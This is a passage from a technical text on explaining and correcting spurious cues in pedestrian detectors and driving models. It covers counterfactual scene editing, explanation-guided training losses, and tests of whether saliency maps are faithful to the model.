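Simulation works well when the suspected cause affects the whole scene, as low sun does by changing shadows and reflections. It also lets a changed driving decision affect what the camera records next, which an edited photograph can't do. The realistic simulator in the SEDE experiments needed 100 seconds per image, so producing three versions each of 200 scenes at that rate would take about 17 hours. A network may also behave differently on simulated images, as the head-pose classifiers in those experiments did.

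Staged recordings are the natural choice for a sealed camera unit or a detector that combines sensors. Road paint can reflect a laser differently from asphalt, so erasing a crossing from the camera image alone may leave it in the lidar data. Removing the stripes on a test track removes them from both. But 20 staged pairs would be far too few to confirm a drop of 5.5 percentage points, because that is only about one extra miss in 20. A team would have to compare confidence scores instead, or use the track only to check a handful of results from edited photographs.

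### How realistic are generated scenes?

Newer image and video generators make such edits much easier. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) follows written instructions to remove, replace or insert vehicles in recorded scenes, and its evaluation covers traffic realism and editing time. Its 30 test scenes come from Waymo's recordings and contain few pedestrians because the work concentrates on vehicles. *HelloWorld* (2026) can add a pedestrian who steps out from in front of a parked bus without changing the road layout or the car's own path. Its example scenes look like useful test material, but a developer has to know that nothing else in an edited scene has changed before relying on it.

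*SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the internal representation of its driving model responds more to objects that matter for driving than to the weather. An image editor removed the car ahead from 400 pictures, inserted a pedestrian into another 400, and made night and rain versions of the first 400. Two people inspected all the results and rejected a picture if the requested change was incomplete, the road, camera angle or other road users had changed, or artefacts were visible. They rejected and replaced 1.82 per cent of the first attempts, or about 29 of 1,600.

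The measure was the size of the change in the representation z relative to its original size:

S = ‖z(edited) − z(original)‖ / ‖z(original)‖

For their model, S averaged 0.736 for the edits to cars and pedestrians and 0.520 for night and rain, a ratio of 1.41. For DINOv2, the general image network on which the model builds, the ratio was 0.43. This supports the claim that training shifted the representation towards road users. It doesn't show that the planned path changed for the right reasons, because S measures only the representation. The network may also respond to traces of editing that people can't see and so can't reject. The test lacks a control edit of plain road, which would have shown how much of the 0.736 comes from the editing itself.

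A developer can automate part of the inspection by comparing the pixels outside the edited area with the original image. This would catch mistakes like the parked cars that vanished in the sparse autoencoder experiments. The comparison doesn't work for edits that change the scene to night or add rain, because they change every pixel.

Driving world models generate video by predicting the next camera images from the previous ones and a planned path, so a developer can use them to test what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that the generated video often shows something else. If a red car pulls out of a side street in the recording, for example, the model receives only the images from before that moment and the new path. Nothing in this input indicates that the red car will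 appear, so the model leaves it out, and the developer has removed the danger as well as changed the braking.

A real recording can't show what the camera would have seen if the car had driven differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the CARLA simulator, where they could run the same scene again. For each of 186 cases, they recorded the original drive, a drive at a changed speed, and a drive at that changed speed without the event. They then scored videos generated by two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld. A score of 0 means that the generated video is as far from the true outcome as the drive without the event, and 1 means that it matches the true outcome. Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld scored 0.31.

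They then moved the images of the real event into the new camera position and used the world model to fill in only the gaps. This raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67, but each case took about 90 to 110 seconds instead of 45. The test covers one second of driving, in which the other vehicles follow a script and don't react. Over longer periods they would react, so there would be no single recorded event to preserve. A team that uses a world model for paired tests should at least check that the vehicles and people from the recording are still there.

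### When a driving model takes an effect for a cause

A spurious cue can do more damage in a model that controls a car than in a detector, because the model's actions affect its next input, whereas a detector's output does not change cues such as the stripes of a crossing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can therefore learn to brake when the light is on. When this network drives the car, no human presses the pedal to turn the light on, so if a pedestrian walks into the road, the light stays off and the car continues.

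The usual test on held-out recordings can't reveal this mistake, because a human was driving in those too and the light was on at the right moments. The faulty network may even score better. De Haan and colleagues showed this with the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The network trained with this addition predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data than the one trained without it, but played worse.

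De Haan and colleagues also cite results by Wang and colleagues from a driving simulation in the game *GTA V*. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989, where lower is better), but had more collisions on average (6.49 compared with 3.38). De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence for causal confusion in realistic settings. The result fits their account, but the collision counts vary a lot (±5.72 and ±2.55), and comparing two separately trained networks doesn't show what either responded to. Finding that out requires changing the past positions given to a trained network and checking whether it brakes differently.

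The developer can easily test the dashboard light by switching it on in pictures of an empty road and off in pictures with a pedestrian ahead, then checking whether the planned braking follows the light or the person. Many current end-to-end models also receive the car's past motion, which they can rely on in the same way as the light, because a car that has been slowing down usually keeps slowing down. But past motion is also useful information, and it is harder to edit because the camera images reveal some of it. If the developer edits the speed but not the earlier images, the inputs contradict each other, and the model may respond to the contradiction.

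De Haan and colleagues also proposed a way to find the right causes during training. They describe the driver's decision with a causal model, which consists of a diagram and a set of equations. Each of n factors either influences the driver or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible diagrams, or 1,024 for ten factors. One network learns to act under all of them, with the excluded factors set to zero. An expert then says what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between diagrams. Alternatively, the program tries out the diagrams and keeps the one that earns the highest reward. They report that the method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert also labels situations the network gets into.

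Letting the versions act on the road is dangerous because the wrong one could run someone over, so this would have to happen in a simulator. The method also needs a list of separate factors to switch on and off, which a camera image doesn't provide. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that the demonstrations used simplified environments with an artificially added cue. It deals only with networks that copy their own previous action. Because that cue is known in advance, the network can learn from recordings alone. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look, assuming that a driver who brakes for a pedestrian is looking at the pedestrian and not at the dashboard.

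## Using explanations to correct training

Once paired edits have confirmed that the hypothetical crossing detector relies on the stripes, the developer has to weaken that reliance by training on counterexamples, correcting the labels, penalising reliance on the stripes during training, or suppressing the network's internal representation of them. Only the last two approaches need an explanation method.

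### Changing the data

A counterexample is an image in which the spurious cue points to the wrong answer. The crossing detector needs pictures of people away from crossings and of crossings without people. The supplier can record such scenes, generate them in a simulator, or erase crossings from existing photographs.

In the paired edits, the stripes accounted for 5.5 percentage points of recall. If the effect is similar elsewhere, a repair that deals only with the stripes would raise recall away from crossings from 70 to about 75.5 per cent. New recordings of people beside parked vans could raise it further because they also supply the missing poses and lighting. Repeating old images is cheaper but helps less. The supplier has 19 pedestrians on crossings for every one elsewhere, and showing each of the others 19 times would balance the numbers without adding any new people.

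Some evidence from detectors suggests that this approach works. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) cites earlier work in which removing the context from some training images made models rely on it less, without reducing performance. HUDD's results suggest that ordinary new images can provide most of the gain from retraining.

Correcting labels helps if the labels caused the problem. If the labellers overlooked people between parked vans, those people count as background, and training penalises the network for detecting them. But if every pedestrian already has a correct box, relabelling won't change the mix of scenes.

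### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty on explanations to the training error. For one image, the quantity to minimise is

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼgⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual classification error, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₖ is the network's probability for class k. In the second term, Aⱼ is 1 for pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The gradient gⱼ = ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂xⱼ measures how much a slight change to pixel j changes the sum of the log probabilities. The third term keeps the network's parameters θᵢ small, as in much ordinary training.

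If λ₁ is too small, the classification error dominates and the network keeps using the stripes. If it is too large, the network can minimise the penalty by giving the same output for every image, which is no better than random guessing. Ross and colleagues recommend a weight that makes the first two terms about equally large. They used 1,000 in most of their experiments, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

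Developers normally choose the weight of such a penalty by comparing the model's accuracy on validation images. Ross and colleagues advise against this if those images contain the same misleading cue as the training images. The supplier's validation images do contain it, so a penalty that stops the model from relying on the cue could look harmful because it lowers validation accuracy.

In their best-known test, the network recognised handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, accuracy was 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent in the test. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as the network achieved on digits without squares. In a simpler task with tiny coloured images, 50 marked images were enough to switch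 the network from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some. The networks were small, and none of the data came from driving.

Applying the loss to the crossing detector requires a change. Suppose a candidate box has a raw score z and a confidence p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With only two outcomes, the sum of the log probabilities is log p + log(1 − p), and its gradient is

g = (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x

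The penalty is zero at p = 0.5, however strongly z depends on the stripes. It would therefore be weakest for uncertain detections, where the stripes are most likely to decide the outcome. The developer should penalise the gradient of z itself instead.

The mask should cover the stripes but not the person's feet or shadow, which are real evidence of a pedestrian. It should also cover empty crossings, where the developer can start from the highest-scoring candidate box.

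The choice of explanation method also affects the result. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, raised accuracy on three unfamiliar photo collections by 2.4 to 5.5 points.

### Guidance with object boxes

Drawing masks is expensive, whereas detection datasets already contain bounding boxes. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether boxes are precise enough. They trained image classifiers, not detectors, on the everyday photographs of VOC and COCO. Their "Energy loss" rewards a high value of

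E = Σⱼ Mⱼrⱼ / Σⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is the positive attribution of pixel j and Mⱼ is 1 inside the object's box and 0 outside. E is therefore the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box.

An older alternative, the L₁ loss, pushes attribution towards the same high value everywhere in the box, including any background in its corners. The Energy loss lets the network use any part of the box. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50 per cent, results hardly changed with the Energy loss but became markedly worse with the L₁ loss. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) also avoids making attribution fill the box, because in medical images the box is often much larger than the abnormality, and a network that had to fill it would learn to use healthy tissue.

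With boxes for only 25 VOC images, 1 per cent of the training data, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, and the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Some networks improved on both measures, but Rao and colleagues found a trade-off overall. One would expect this when the test photographs contain the same helpful backgrounds as the training ones.

They also trained classifiers on artificial pictures in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land, then tested them on pictures that mixed birds and backgrounds. With bounding boxes for 1 per cent of the training images, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 43.4 to 56.1 per cent with the Energy loss and to 51.1 per cent with the L₁ loss. With two classes, even 56.1 per cent is only slightly better than guessing.

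Rao and colleagues then reversed the task, so that the classifier had to recognise the background and ignore the bird. Guidance also helped here, raising accuracy in the worst group from 56.6 to 62.8 per cent. The method steers the network towards whatever region the developer marks, so a badly chosen region will make the network worse. For the crossing detector, a box around the pedestrian would discourage the network from using stripes on the rest of the road but still allow it to use those between the pedestrian's feet.

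### Reveal to Revise

Someone still has to find the spurious cue and mark it in each image. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, automated much of this work in a four-step cycle:

1. The program looks for suspicious concepts with concept relevance propagation, or for clusters of unusual explanations. A person decides which ones are spurious.
2. The program fits a direction in the network's activations to the cue, then uses layer-wise relevance propagation to locate the cue in each image. This produces the masks.
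3. The developer corrects the network.
4. The developer tests it on images with the cue added and measures how much relevance the cue still receives. The cycle then starts again with the next cue.

One way to correct the network is a gradient penalty like that of Ross and colleagues. Pahde and colleagues use the gradient of the raw score and divide by its overall size, so the network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking all its gradients equally. Another is concept suppression, which changes the activations a of one layer:

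a′ = a + γh

Here h is the direction for the cue and γ sets the size of the change. One version works on the finished network and needs no retraining. It moves each image's activations along h to the average level of images without the cue. The other version works during retraining and moves every image's activations to the average level of images with the cue. The cue then no longer distinguishes one class from another, so the network has to rely on other features.

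The data were medical photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of children's hands. The networks had learned to use sticking plasters, rulers and skin markings in the photographs. Pahde and colleagues also inserted a piece of text into some training images of one class and into every test image. They retrained only the last layers. The table shows the results for the skin lesion images with inserted text.

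| Network | Correction | Relevance on the text | Accuracy with the text in every image | Accuracy on original test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16 | Gradient penalty | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradient penalty | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Gradient penalty | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
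| EfficientNet-B0 | Suppression without retraining | 62.5% | 29.8% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Suppression during retraining | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

The gradient penalty worked well for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet. For VGG-16, it removed most of the relevance from the text, but the network was still wrong about two out of three images. Suppression during retraining raised EfficientNet's accuracy by 49 points, although the text received slightly more relevance than before. A developer who judged these repairs by their relevance maps would have picked the wrong one for EfficientNet.

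The gains were smaller for cues that were already in the data. After three rounds of correction for these cues, VGG-16's accuracy rose by 0.6 points on images with skin markings, 3.0 points on images with plasters and 3.1 points on images with rulers. Accuracy on the original images hardly changed. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle by using the fitted direction to search for affected images that the first pass missed.

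Concept suppression is riskier when the direction mixes two concepts. In the example from the concept tests, the direction fitted for stripes was h = (0.8, 0.6), where the second number belongs to a neuron that responds to legs. An image of a pedestrian on a crossing might have activations of (1, 1), which gives a level of 1.4 along h. Moving it to the level of empty roads, which is 0, subtracts 1.4h and leaves (−0.12, 0.16), so the leg neuron loses 84 per cent of its activation. The repaired detector could then also miss people on crossings.

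### Better maps with the same behaviour

The main objection to training on explanations is that the network may learn to produce better maps without changing what it relies on. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, but erasing a crossing is a large one. Suppose the stripes add 3s to a pedestrian's raw score, where s is their brightness from 0 to 1. The gradient is 3, and the penalty is high. Now suppose that retraining changes this contribution to

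3 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5)))

For bright stripes, the gradient is now about 0.003 and the map shows almost nothing, but erasing the stripes still lowers the score by 3.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested how closely saliency maps relate to a network's behaviour on chest X-rays. In one experiment, 90 per cent of the training images with pneumonia came from one viewing direction, and the test set reversed this link. They compared a gradient penalty called GradMask with two methods that alter the image outside the marked region. They scored the maps by their overlap (IoU) with that region. An AUC below 0.5, the value for random guessing, means that the network is systematically wrong.

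| Training | AUC in the reversed test | Overlap of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled background pixels | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Similar activations with and without the background | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask produced the best maps, but the network it trained did no better than guessing. This was still an improvement on ordinary training, which had an AUC far below 0.5. The method in the last row had the best AUC, although its maps were worse than those from ordinary training. Ranking the methods by their maps would therefore have given the wrong order for AUC. In a second task, detecting enlarged hearts, the penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.57. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test data were large.

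In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) made the most direct comparison between penalties and changes to the data. They placed small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added cues that correlated with the type of garment: a coloured square, a kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the test, the cues were random. Penalties on the maps raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6. Training the network on additional views that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

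This favours counterexamples, but Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's weight by its accuracy on the same test that they report, so all the gains are somewhat overstated. The advantage also depended on how easily the cue could be cut out of the picture. It was clearest for squares and backgrounds and weaker for the tint. In a street scene, the light of a street lamp is harder to remove than stripes.

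Training with a penalty also uses masks, which ordinary training lacks. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes controls that received the same masks or boxes without a penalty on the maps. Its method penalises a region outside the box only if the region contributes to the prediction. The paper reports better accuracy and better-placed maps for image classifiers and, in a preliminary test, for a program that clicks on screen elements. The classifiers' maps were also checked with explanation methods not used in training, which is sensible because a network can learn to produce the desired maps for one particular method.

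### Testing the repaired detector

To find out whether a repair changed the crossing detector, the developer has to measure its detections on scenes that were not used in the repair. These should include pedestrians away from crossings in streets that the training data do not cover. The paired edit is another useful test. If the stripes' share of the saliency map has fallen from 35 to 8 per cent, but erasing the crossing still lowers detection by 5 points more than the control edit does, the repair has improved only the map.

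If the training data include edited photographs, the developer should use different editing software for the test, because the network may have learned to recognise traces left by the first program. The developer also needs one set of scenes for choosing λ₁ and a separate set for measuring the final result.

Dembinsky and colleagues separate the object from the cue with the measure

Φ = accuracy with only the object − accuracy with only the cue

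The corresponding tests for a pedestrian detector use images of people on plain asphalt, where it should detect everyone, and images of empty crossings, where it should detect nobody. A further test on unlit crossings would show whether the corrected network now relies on street lamps instead of stripes. Recall on ordinary crossings also has to stay high, because a penalty can damage the features the network uses to detect legs and feet.

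### Applications to driving models

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from digits, X-rays and everyday photographs. One of the few tests in driving is *GABRIL*, which builds its gaze records into training by adding a term to the imitation error:

λ · ‖activation map − gaze map‖²

The gaze map combines the driver's gaze in the current frame with fainter traces from frames just before and after it, because people remember what they have seen and often look at objects that will soon matter. The driving data consisted of 71 minutes in the CARLA simulator. The method improved on plain imitation by 76 per cent more than the next best method did, which doesn't mean that the car drove 76 per cent better. The result concerns driving and not just maps, and the network needs no eye tracker after training.

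*FocusDrive* (2026) also trains a planner on marked regions, which were selected automatically and then reviewed by people. The model refers to image regions in its reasoning before it plans a path. Some other repairs for driving models don't use explanations. For example, *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes how ChauffeurNet randomly withholds the car's past motion during training, so the network can't always copy what the car was already doing.

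Attention weights are convenient to penalize because many planners already compute them, but the penalty could make the attention look right without changing the driving. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) compared attention with each object's measured effect on a planner in more than 80,000 synthetic scenes. Attention missed some objects that affected the driving and highlighted others that had little or no effect.

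Attribution maps may still help developers decide which scenes need attention. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) found that signs of over-reliance in the maps of three planners correlated with trajectory error on nuScenes recordings and helped predict collision risk. Developers could use this correlation to decide what new data to collect, but it can't show that correcting the maps would reduce the errors.

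### When the crossing should count

Removing every influence of the crossing would be a mistake, because people are more likely to appear there. *Contextual Object Detection with a Few Relevant Neighbors* (2017) improved detection on VOC and COCO by using the surrounding objects. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) attributes some of a detector's serious errors to its making too little use of the background.

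A pedestrian detector should take a crossing into account when it classifies a blurred shape, but the crossing should make hardly any difference when the person is clearly visible. Suppose a pedestrian is present at a given spot 10 per cent of the time on a crossing and 1 per cent of the time elsewhere. A blurred shape that is 20 times as likely to appear with a pedestrian as without one raises these probabilities to 69 and 17 per cent. A clear figure that is 10,000 times as likely to appear with a pedestrian raises them to 99.9 and 99 per cent. If erasing the stripes makes the detector miss a person in full view, it relies too much on the crossing.

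This makes a moderate penalty more suitable than a ban. Ross and colleagues also discouraged the use of marked pixels rather than deleting them, partly because people can mark the wrong ones. Another solution is to exclude the crossing from the pedestrian score and give it to the planner as a separate input. The car can then slow down before an empty crossing, and missing stripes don't lower the score of someone walking across the road.

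## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

If one saliency map for the invented crossing detector marks the stripes and another marks the pedestrian's legs, a developer can't tell which is right by looking at them. The developer also can't check the maps directly against what the network computes, because that is what the maps are meant to reveal. Tests of faithfulness therefore check for effects that would be expected if a map were right. For instance, removing the marked pixels should lower the detector's score, and replacing the trained network with a random one should change the map. These tests can still accept a wrong map or reject a right one.

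### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test ranks the pixels from highest to lowest value on the map, removes them in that order, usually by painting them black, and runs the detector after each step. It then plots the detector's score against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

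We can assume the three regions from the D-RISE example are the same size. The detector scores 0.9 with the person and the crossing visible, 0.6 with only the person, 0.3 with only the crossing, and 0 with neither.

| Order of importance on the map | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, crossing, sky | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Crossing, person, sky | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
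| Sky, person, crossing | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The areas depend only on the order of importance, and the correct order gets the best areas. A map that gives the crossing a third of the importance and one that gives it 1 per cent both get 0.25, as long as the crossing comes second. But a developer looking for spurious cues wants to know how large that share is.

The two areas in each row sum to 0.9 because the effects of the regions are additive. They are no longer additive when either of two cues is enough. If a detector can recognise people by either the head or the legs, deleting the legs alone changes nothing, while inserting the legs alone restores the full score, so it is worth running both tests.

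As with D-RISE's masks, the black patches themselves may cause part of the drop. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on pictures with the marked pixels removed. Such pictures are then part of its training data, but the test evaluates the retrained network instead of the one in the car.

A test can also favour methods that resemble it. On COCO, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.044 for D-RISE, 0.046 for plain gradients and 0.076 for Grad-CAM. The insertion areas were 0.562, 0.456 and 0.405. They scored the curves with the match score that D-RISE uses to weight its masks, whereas their gradient maps explained only the class probability. This gave D-RISE an advantage, yet its deletion result was only slightly better than that of plain gradients.

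### Weak detections look well explained

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) reports deletion tests on YOLOv8s, a small general-purpose detector, using two collections of video filmed from cars, PIE and JAAD. The tests covered 300 correctly detected pedestrians from each collection, in crops about three times as wide and as high as the person's box. D-RISE had an average deletion area of 0.112, compared with 0.350 for EigenCAM, which shows the dominant pattern in one layer's activations. EigenCAM is a weak baseline because it doesn't take the class or the box into account.

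The table groups the pedestrians by the detector's confidence in the full picture. The starting score is the detector's score for the untouched crop, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Dataset and confidence | Average starting score | Average deletion area for D-RISE | Area divided by starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
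| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

A curve that starts at 0.229 can't have a large area under it, however poor the map, so the areas alone make the explanations look best when the detector is least confident. Across all 600 pedestrians, the correlation between the area and the starting score was 0.76. Dividing the area by the starting score removes most of this trend, though Florez-Zela found that the ratio becomes unstable when the detector barely finds the person in the crop.

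The audit therefore compared pedestrians with similar starting scores. With the same detector and explanation method, the areas in the three middle groups were still 0.034 to 0.048 larger on PIE than on JAAD. A good result on one set of streets doesn't carry over to another, so a team should repeat the test on pictures from the roads where its cars will drive.

The audit lacks an easily added baseline, a map that just colours in the person's box. The box fills about a ninth of the crop. According to the text, the program removes up to half of the crop, but the list of settings gives 30 per cent. If the score fell evenly to zero as the box disappeared, the area would be 0.11 of the starting score using the first figure, or 0.19 using the second. D-RISE's ratios run from 0.15 to 0.27, so a map made without the network might have done as well or better.

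Tests that look for a drop in the score do not work for missed pedestrians, because their scores are already near zero. The developer can instead delete the regions that the explanation map marks as evidence against a person, such as a parked van, and check whether the score rises.

### Overlap with the object

The pointing game is the brightest-point test from the ODAM experiments. Its energy version measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's box. Both are popular and easy to calculate. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, lists the energy version, insertion and deletion as the three most common measures.

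Overlap with the bounding box measures plausibility. As Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge, it can penalise a faithful map of a model that relies on context. In the D-RISE example, the person raised the crossing detector's score by 0.30 above the mean and the crossing raised it by 0.15. If the crossing lies outside the box, a perfectly faithful map has an energy score of 67 per cent, while a map that simply fills the box scores 100 per cent.

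Some of the score also comes from people's tendency to centre the subject when they take photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a comparison in which a baseline that always points to the centre of the picture was right 27.8 per cent of the time. Human judgement doesn't correct for any of this. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) found that people accept a map that covers too much of the picture more readily than one that covers too little of the object. A broad patch over a pedestrian and some road may therefore pass as a good explanation.

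Overlap scores have a narrower use in crowd scenes, where they show whether a method can produce a distinct map for each person. Grad-CAM can't do this. A low score for a single image is a reason to check whether the model is relying on the background, and a developer who treats the score as a defect of the map may overlook this evidence about the model.

### Planted cues

The coloured dots beside fire hydrants in the D-RISE experiments were a planted cue. A developer can test any explanation method in the same way, in four steps:

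1. Add a cue to the training pictures of one class and train a copy of the network on them.
2. Move or remove the cue in test pictures to confirm that the copy really uses it.
3. Compute the maps and check whether they mark the cue.
4. Repeat the third step with a network trained without the cue. Its maps should not mark it.

The second step is necessary because a network may ignore the planted cue if the object is easier to recognise. A map that does not highlight the cue is then correct.

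Another approach is to change the task so that only one object can determine the answer. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. In this example, the maps correctly marked the espresso. However, the network was only about 77 per cent accurate, and when it answered wrongly, there is no way to tell which photograph the map should have marked.

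A method's success in finding a planted dot is little evidence that it can find stripes under a pedestrian's feet. For the crossing detector, the developer should plant a feature similar to the stripes in size and position, such as a patch of darker asphalt beneath the pedestrians, and use the same mask size as in the real investigation.

### Small changes to the input

Stability tests change the picture slightly and measure how much the map changes, for example as

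‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖E(x)‖

where E(x) is the map for the original picture x and E(x′) is the map for the altered one. Video supplies suitable pairs for free, since two consecutive frames show almost the same scene. D-RISE also needs a repeat on the identical picture with new random masks, because its maps vary from run to run.

Stability alone does not show whether a map is faithful. The most stable map is one that does not depend on the network, such as a coloured-in box, and an unstable map may accurately reflect an unstable detector. The developer should therefore also record the detector's score, and worry about the map only if it changes while the score and the box stay the same.

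Kindermans and colleagues devised a stricter test in which the network's behaviour provably doesn't change. Suppose a network computes 2x for a pixel of value x. For x = 1, a method that multiplies the input by the gradient gives the pixel an importance of 2. Adding 10 to every pixel value and changing the network to 2x − 20 leaves the output the same but raises the importance to 11 · 2 = 22. Two teams that shift the pixel values of their camera images differently could therefore get different importance maps from equivalent networks.

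### Randomising the network

An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, turns any photograph of a pedestrian into something that looks like a good explanation, but it can't explain a network because it doesn't use one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to find explanation methods with the same defect.

The weight test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map after each layer. The label test trains another copy of the network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. That copy memorises the training set, with over 95 per cent accuracy, but does no better than chance on new pictures. If a method's maps stay the same in either test, they can't help anyone debug the trained network.

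Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately, a change that a map of absolute values doesn't show.

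The tests became popular, and some researchers treated failure as grounds for abandoning a method. Yona and Greenfeld object that the choice of pictures affects the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains no other objects, so even a random network's map may mark the digit. When they instead trained a network to decide whether the lower half of a digit was missing, Guided Backpropagation's maps differed clearly from those for a random network. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the many existing methods. Street scenes contain more objects than a digit picture, which should make the test more informative, but a tight crop around one pedestrian has the same problem as the digit picture.

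In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found faults in both the comparison and the randomisation. The usual similarity measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), depends on the covariance between two maps. Pure noise has a covariance of about zero, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent result. This may partly explain why gradients, which are noisy, do so well.

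Parts of a faithful map can also stay the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the upper layers can't use it, so the map should show the lake as dark both before and after. In ResNet-34, shortcuts carry signals past individual layers, and randomising a single layer sometimes left the outputs much the same, so the map should hardly have changed. When Binder and colleagues instead tested the methods by covering parts of the picture with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods that do better in the weight randomisation test.

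I would not rank methods by this test, and nor would Binder and colleagues.

 Its proper use is to expose a method that ignores the network altogether.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of the weight test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports this test for several methods on 28 pictures, using a network unrelated to driving. For RISE, the classifier version of D-RISE, the maps from before and after the weights were changed had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which would indicate total failure, but a rank correlation of −0.076, and their most important tenths overlapped by 9.6 per cent, about what chance would give. Integrated Gradients had a lower cosine similarity, 0.628, but a higher overlap, 22.5 per cent. Masking maps like those from RISE have a high base value, and the cosine mostly reflects that. For example, the two-pixel maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity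 of 0.995 although their order is reversed.

A later variant avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. As *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes it, the program calculates

Ψ = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

where ξ is the complexity of a map, for example its entropy. *REPEAT* (2024) uses this variant because the original test takes a lot of computing, and explains that a high positive value is desirable: the random network's maps should be more complex. A method that outputs noise for both networks gets about zero, which closes one loophole. However, Ψ doesn't depend on where the maps are bright, so a tidy map of the wrong region can still do well.

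### Randomisation tests on detectors

Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE's saliency maps became unintelligible when they randomised the detector's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without averaging over noisy copies of the image. They explained the class and box coordinates of 15 detections from COCO and rated the change in the maps on six visual criteria, with a maximum score of 7.

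| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, both versions | Integrated Gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

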